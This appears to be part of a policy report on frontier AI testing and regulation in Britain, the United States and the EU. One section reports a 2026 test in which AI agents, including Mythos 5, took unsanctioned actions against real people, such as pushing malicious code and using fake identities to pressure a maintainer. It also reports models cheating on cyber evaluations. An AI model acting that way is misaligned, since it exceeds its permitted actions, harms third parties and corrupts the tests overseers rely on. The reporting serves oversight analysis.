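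They report that the sector already provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. According to the roadmap, it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right interventions. The two sterling figures may not measure the same thing, but the forecast still assumes extraordinary growth, and £11 million is little money to achieve it. Companies will buy a lot of assurance if customers, insurers or the law require it, as happened with the American electrical testing laboratories.

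### When the tester created the risk

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that one of its tests had exposed members of the public to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because they wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

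In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed it through general network monitoring on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. The institute had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. It admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough. A week before the alert, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking strangers, but it was a warning that the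 agents would not keep to the intended methods.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It resumed most testing around the start of October. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned that detection after the event would not be enough. In a later inquiry, AISI (2026) examined how the model's failure to respect limits had contributed, but insisted that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

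The conditions that made the test informative also made it dangerous, and any evaluator that tests for dangerous abilities will face the same conflict. The institute was unusually open about its mistakes, but it investigated itself and chose its own outside reviewer, the evaluator METR. This arrangement is uncomfortably close to the self-assessment that independent testing is supposed to replace.

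### The access dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. It had not given the model to the institute, the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried about growing protectionism among American technology companies. Publicly, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

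Less than a month earlier, the institute had published its account of what Mythos 5 had done, so retaliation was a conceivable motive. Later coverage suggested that the US government was responsible instead. On 24 September the news outlet Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

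The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation to Politico, "Because they're American companies", and reports the official's statement that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This is consistent with the earlier test of GPT-6 Astra, which the US government may have reviewed first. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it also said that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to foreign partners.

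The request was formally voluntary, but the companies had reason to take it seriously. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, in effect barring foreign users from both. The White House was therefore relying on a shadow of hierarchy, the implicit threat of state compulsion, which the British government did not have.

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. AISI continued to publish unwelcome results, reporting on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Fear of losing access evidently had not stopped the institute from publishing such results, but outsiders cannot tell whether that fear led it to soften any of them.

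The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described this as a sign of a softer American stance. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the British government was by then preparing to press for tougher AI security and for international regulation.

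Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, which had launched more than three weeks before Politico's story. Even 17 days can matter, since the two companies launched three models on 22 September alone (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The institute can test a public model as any customer can, but too late for the developer to fix a fault before release.

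### Should it build a market or protect its early access?

The dispute strengthened the case for giving the institute other work. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it can no longer take privileged access for granted, and that other public bodies and American non-profits increasingly compete with it. They want it to help build the British assurance market.

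Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Inspect could become the industry's standard tool, which would make it cheaper for new firms to start. The institute could also help define what an assurance firm must be able to do before it checks AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that qualified, and government departments could then buy from them. This would give British firms customers and a mark of quality that the US government could not take away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate.

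They also want the institute to remain a research hub on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. They advise it not to become a research funder, because that could overstretch its technical staff. It already funds research to some extent, with 60 projects under way in the Alignment Project.

One argument for putting early access first is that it supports work only the institute can do. Private firms can check how a hospital or a power company uses AI, but few could test an unreleased frontier model and combine the results with secret intelligence, and none could brief ministers with the authority of a government body. Early access also helps with recruitment. AISI advertises priority access to top models to applicants, so without it the institute could lose some of the staff its other work depends on.

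An assurance market would not make up for that loss. It mostly deals with organisations that use AI, and frontier model developers could ignore a British certification scheme unless their customers insisted on it. The institute's roles would also conflict, because it would set requirements for firms, supply their tools and test models alongside them.

Market-building is worth doing in addition to keeping early access to models, especially where it reuses what the institute already makes, such as Inspect, its evaluation framework. Inspect is credible largely because the people who maintain it use it on the most advanced models. If ministers had to choose between the two, a reason to keep early access is that it would be harder to rebuild.

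### Would a legal power help?

Parliament could require companies to submit frontier models for testing before offering them in Britain. Companies that refused would then lose their advantage over those that cooperated, and the institute's access to models would no longer depend on who was running each developer.

Such a law would probably not have prevented the dispute of 2026. The US government's request seems to have held the companies back more than any unwillingness of their own, and a British duty would have left them with contradictory instructions from two governments. If the US government had imposed export restrictions again, American law could have forbidden what British law required. A company facing that conflict could delay its launch in Britain or decide not to launch there.

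Giving the institute legal powers to compel developers could also reduce their voluntary cooperation. Developers now share data with it, let it switch off their filters and allow it to attack their internal monitors. Legislators would struggle to specify all of this in advance, and once penalties were possible, a company's lawyers would have reason to advise it to do only what the law required. The institute would have to defend its demands in court, which might not suit an organisation that recruits researchers by promising them the pace of a startup.

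This objection has some force but is easy to exaggerate. A company that has to deal with the institute anyway has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it, and goodwill is not very secure if another government can suspend it with a request.

A reserve power might provide most of the benefit of mandatory testing. Testing would stay voluntary unless a company refused without good reason, in which case a minister could order it to submit a model. Cooperative developers would notice little difference, while others would have more reason to cooperate. For American models, Britain would still need an understanding with the US government about which of them tests first and how long the other must wait.

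## The US federal testing centre and voluntary review of new models

The US counterpart to the British institute is a Department of Commerce centre that tests frontier models with their developers' consent and cannot require a test. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second kind of review, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has the decisive role. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter that in effect took two released models off the market. Some critics now argue that the United States licenses frontier models without having passed a licensing law.

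### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the centre as the US AI Safety Institute after Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute remained in place.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. FedScoop noted that the new name dropped "safety" but the centre's main role stayed largely the same.

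On 29 September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The centre's latest name followed, and by 12 October news agencies were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

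### What the centre does with willing partners

The centre signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). In return, the centre planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements for testing and research tied to national security (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then the centre had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions, according to the official announcement reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

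All this is collaboration, whereas the centre acts as an orchestrator when it helps others to test. NIST lists a consortium with six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation, and a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. The centre's guidance includes a paper on why evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results, and another on the difficulty of monitoring AI after release. More recently, it published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, which had become an urgent subject after the British institute's accident. Its draft on measuring "uplift", roughly how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

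Evaluators can ignore all of this guidance. The centre may have more influence through government purchasing, because it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, evaluate AI during procurement. OSHA influenced manufacturers through their customers in much the same way.

The centre can assess a model without an agreement with its developer if the weights are public. It did this with two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and published findings on both. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the centre's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

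According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, the centre is to lead unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. These duties are an awkward combination because the centre has to look for dangerous faults in American models while defending their makers against such regulation.

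### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the administration's hands-off policy became harder to maintain. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, gives this account and describes the order Trump signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

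The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 deals with new models, and gives the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to design a process in which a developer could take part as follows:

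1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
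4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order includes the Commerce Department only as one of those consulted, through NIST's director, and does not mention the testing centre. It also covers much less than the centre's agreements. For example, it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

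Under the order's text, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes them as the 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss risks if it is too short, if the criteria are too narrow or if major developers decline to take part. The order provides no new money.

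Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as the end of proposals for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created such a regime without a statute.

The promise limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. A developer can decline the review without breaking any rule, but the order does not protect it if the government objects to its model on other grounds.

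### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry partners was set for the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

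The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This had not changed by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can contest it. Secrecy about the benchmark itself is easy to defend, because developers could train their models to a published hacking test and foreign intelligence services could learn from it which abilities the NSA fears most. These reasons do not apply to the procedure. In July a law firm could tell its clients only that the procedures, standards and definitions were unavailable (HSF Kramer's *License to model*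 (2026)). This lack of information is a poor basis for voluntary cooperation by any company that was not at the White House meeting.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, before any framework existed, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic, the letter required it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

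In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains the probable legal basis. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule requires. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

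Rozenshtein finds this legal theory plausible for a model's weights but doubtful for ordinary use over the internet, where the weights never leave the company's servers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export control as a last resort when it refused. Anthropic replied that the partner had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. No independent body had examined both accounts, though an outside evaluator could help to settle this kind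 of dispute.

The controls did not last long. By late July the British institute was testing Mythos 5, so at least one foreign government had access again.

OpenAI changed its own plans two weeks after the letter. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

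### Has voluntary review become licensing?

Adam Conner, who wrote the Lawfare article, makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps add up to one because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

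| Feature of a licensing system | Review of American frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A legal duty to apply | None under the order |
| Published criteria | None; the benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Official approval before release | Yes in practice for the broad launch of GPT-5.6 |
| A penalty for releasing without approval | Uncertain; the government acted against Anthropic, but over the safeguards on models already released |
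| A route of appeal | None published |

Conner is right about GPT-5.6. Its developer had planned an open launch, held back because officials asked, and went ahead once they agreed. The Anthropic case is weaker evidence than he suggests, because nobody has shown that the company skipped a review. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that opposed the controls, notes that Anthropic had discussed its models' cyber risks with the administration many times. The case proves that the government can stop a model, which is enough to make other companies cautious, but not that refusing a review provokes the government to do so.

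There is less evidence for the months since August. The official who defended the request to withhold new models from Britain described prior American testing as the policy for every new frontier model, which sounds like a standing requirement. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has released a covered model without review, or what consequences followed. "Licensing in practice" describes June and July 2026 well, and it is reasonable to suspect that it also describes the months since.

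The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cyber defence and keep the country's lead in AI. JURIST reports that officials contrasted their work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what they called Biden's top-down approach. The administration's defenders can add that GPT-5.6's broad launch was delayed by only 12 days, and that a government which learns of a dangerous new hacking ability cannot wait for Congress. Even Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Some critics wanted more control, including Representative Don Beyer, co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, who objected that the order still allowed companies to release powerful models.

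Urgency is a good argument for an emergency power, but it does not explain why the rules should stay secret months after the emergency, or why officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. A shadow of hierarchy improves conduct only if companies know what they will be penalised for. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Under such a system, a developer may learn to stay on good terms with officials without making its models safer.

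### Closer to the White House

The centre's independence from these decisions has shrunk. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

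A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions were made. This practical reason is believable because the order divides a single review among three lead agencies and several advisers, and the people with the most experience of testing models work in a department that is only consulted.

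The centre's results lose credibility if its testers answer to officials who also decide which companies may launch, because readers cannot tell whether a favourable result reflects the model's safety or the company's political standing. This is another instance of the competence-control trade-off, and the White House has chosen control. The informality makes the problem worse, because Congress can question Lutnick, who formally runs the centre, while other people direct its work.

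### Proposals for independent and compulsory testing

The most modest reform would keep the review voluntary but have outside assessors check the NSA's work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as the assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a bank or a power company could find out whether it qualified.

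The government could do this quickly, and the published criteria would make it harder to reserve early access for political allies. But the assessors would be less independent than they look, because they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably be good at finding technical errors in the benchmark but less willing to tell their main customer that it had treated a company unfairly.

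A compulsory system needs legislation from Congress. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. NYU Stern notes that a mandatory regime would most need a government test of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the order already calls for one.

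Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give outside testers much more weight. In an essay published days before the Commerce Department's letter, he proposed that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he goes further, calling for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government stop dangerous training as well as release. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

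Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is serious. Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and Congress would have to rely on people from those same companies to explain what a sensible test looks like. Anthropic has another interest in the plan, since it lost more than anyone else from the government's unchecked discretion in June. Neither interest makes the plan wrong. Whether it entrenched the leading companies would depend on details such as who wrote the tests, who paid the assessors and how large a developer had to be before the duties applied.

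The present arrangement is at least as open to the same objection. Officials discussed the framework with industry partners in private, and under the order developers help choose who gets their models first. If the largest companies shaped those rules to suit themselves, nobody outside those discussions could find out. A bill in Congress would at least have a public text, which smaller companies could read and argue against before it became law.

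## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike Britain and the United States, the European Union has a law that binds the developers of frontier models, the AI Act of 2024. The act gives little detail about how developers should meet their duties, so the European Commission recruited independent experts to write a more detailed text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies may decline to sign the code but must still meet the duties, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

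### What the Act left open

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law updated to July 2026, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to document how it trained and tested the model and to give information to businesses that build on the model. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

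Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify how much testing is enough.

Article 56 requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states had originally proposed such codes. The idea apparently came from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for these models and asked for "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

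Under the Act, the Commission could write common rules itself if the drafting failed or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Companies that disliked the idea of a code therefore had a good reason to help with it.

### Who wrote the code

In July 2024 the AI Office invited participants and opened a consultation, which drew 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The office divided the work among four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and risk management inside companies. The office chose unpaid independent experts to chair the groups and write the drafts.

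Thirteen experts produced the final text. The chairs of the three groups on systemic risk were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake, and Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international safety report that the British institute coordinated.

The code changed a great deal between versions. The first draft, from November 2024, had 36 pages. The second, a month later, had 66 and included performance indicators. The third draft, from March 2025, replaced the indicators with tighter reporting duties, and the European Commission (2025) told participants not to expect the indicators to return. The third draft contained 16 commitments on systemic risk, while the final version has ten. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

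Participants could comment in writing on each draft, but providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants met the chairs mainly in plenary sessions where few people could speak, although the chairs could hold extra meetings with anyone who asked.

The AI Office let outsiders draft the voluntary code but kept some control. It set the timetable, gave legal advice and suggested, in a note added to the second draft, that its own guidelines might be a better place to discuss what counts as systemic risk. It also wrote the template for the training-data summary, although Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the subjects for a code. Every provider must use that template, whether or not it signs the code.

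The chairs used their independence on the day the code came out, criticising the Commission in public more bluntly than a contractor usually would a client. In a joint statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but said the Commission lacked the staff to use it. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of monitoring developments at the frontier. They also pointed out that the British institute had recruited better, even though it had no regulation to enforce.

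### What signing gives a provider

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code's official web page, describes three chapters:

- **Transparency** contains a standard form on which a provider records the information about a model that the Act requires.
- **Copyright** sets out practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy.
- **Safety and Security** describes how to manage systemic risk, and matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

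On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code was adequate. Providers that follow the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A harmonised standard would give a stronger legal presumption of compliance.

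The main benefit of signing is easier supervision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and will trust them more because they are open about what they do. It may also take their commitments into account when setting a fine. The AI Office promised to assume good faith from signatories that needed time to implement all their commitments. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The office must review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each revised version.

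A company that does not sign the code has the same duties and must prove that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code in a gap analysis. The company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

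### One duty in detail: assessing systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* explains that the risk must be able to spread at scale and must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, according to the text quoted in Prighter's *Article 55*.

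A company could claim to have done this with a few tests of its own. The code asks a signatory to go through four steps before release:

1. **Identify the risks.** The provider looks for any systemic risk its model might pose. It must always include the four that ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation, lists from the code's appendix: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.
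2. **Analyse each one.** The provider writes scenarios of how harm could happen, runs tests that include open-ended exploration, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** For this it needs measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. It also needs a safety margin, in case the tests underestimated the model or someone gets around the safeguards.
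4. **Act on the decision.** If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The provider describes its method in a document called a framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before releasing the model and reassess at least once a year.

The provider also chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable. The code therefore regulates how a provider decides much more than what it decides. A lenient provider could set a high threshold and still follow the procedure, though it would have to justify that threshold in writing to the AI Office.

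For each model, the provider then writes a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable and which changes would undermine that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the company's interpretation of the scores. The provider may black out parts of the report only if national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American models, since the US government's tests of hacking ability are classified.

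| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days after the provider finalises it |
| Model report | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim report |
| Updated model report | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

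None of these deadlines gives the AI Office a period to approve a model before release. The full report can arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model. In this respect, the informal American process that delayed GPT-5.6 is more like licensing than the European system is.

### When a provider may go without an outside evaluator

The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a provider may go without them in two cases:

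- It has shown that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model whose safety it has already established.
- It has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and could not secure any.

In either case, the model report must explain why the exception applies. The exception for comparable models is sensible, since a small update does not need a new round of tests. The exception for a shortage of evaluators is easier to abuse. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so a provider may be able to create a shortage by offering them poor access or only a week's notice. The AI Office can reject the provider's explanation, but possibly only after the model is on sale.

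The code's rules on access go well beyond the usual black-box testing. Its examples of adequate access include a model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. But these are only examples, so evaluators and companies can still disagree about how much access a particular test needs.

The code also protects evaluators who test a model after its release. The provider must publish criteria for selecting them and give enough of them free access. It may not retaliate against them by legal or technical means if they follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These provisions only partly solve the problem of evaluators keeping quiet for fear of losing access, because a provider does not have to choose a critical evaluator again for its next model.

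### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. In April 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 28 full signatories. By September eight little-known firms had disappeared from the list and one had joined, so that the position was as follows:

- **Signed in full (21):** The best-known signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.
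- **Signed in part:** xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. It accused the rest of the code of "overreach", according to TechInformed, and has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.
- **Refused:** Meta. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported.

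TechInformed noted in August 2025 that no Chinese company had signed. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were still absent from the list in September 2026.

Who has signed the code matters more than how many have. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and most of the best-known Western ones have signed it. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years unless the Commission changed it. Rules designed for a few rich companies would then apply to many smaller ones, and the AI Office would have far more reports to read.

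### The signatories' taskforce

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. They need one because the code often asks for measures that are "appropriate" or at least "state-of-the-art", and competitors could read those words differently. The taskforce lets the office coordinate companies without issuing a new rule each time. It also brings companies together with the office that may later penalise them, so any interpretation they agree on would be worth publishing. Otherwise, companies outside the taskforce could have trouble finding out what the office considers sufficient.

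Others are also helping to interpret the code, which was itself written to explain the Act. The evaluator METR (2025) hosts a free template for a company's framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October 2026, fifteen months after the code, analyses the legal meaning of a single commitment, the one on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It includes a detailed checklist.

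### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

The duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the change simply: before 2 August 2026 the AI Office could engage with providers informally, and after that date it could compel them. It can now:

- demand documents and other information, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
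- obtain access to a model and evaluate it;
- require a provider to reduce a risk;
- have a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it;
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

The 3% limit applies to any company with an annual turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

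The European Commission intends to start with technical dialogue with companies rather than fines, and to use its new powers where dialogue is not sufficient, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The chairs had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier.

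The Commission's public tone soon sharpened. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked what the Commission could do. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that it could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### The first requests for information

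The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. Some providers of the most advanced models had to answer further questions about:

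- how they protect their models and buildings against theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some leading providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. This is consistent with the promise of lighter supervision for cooperative companies, but it means outsiders cannot tell from the requests which companies the Commission has examined most closely.

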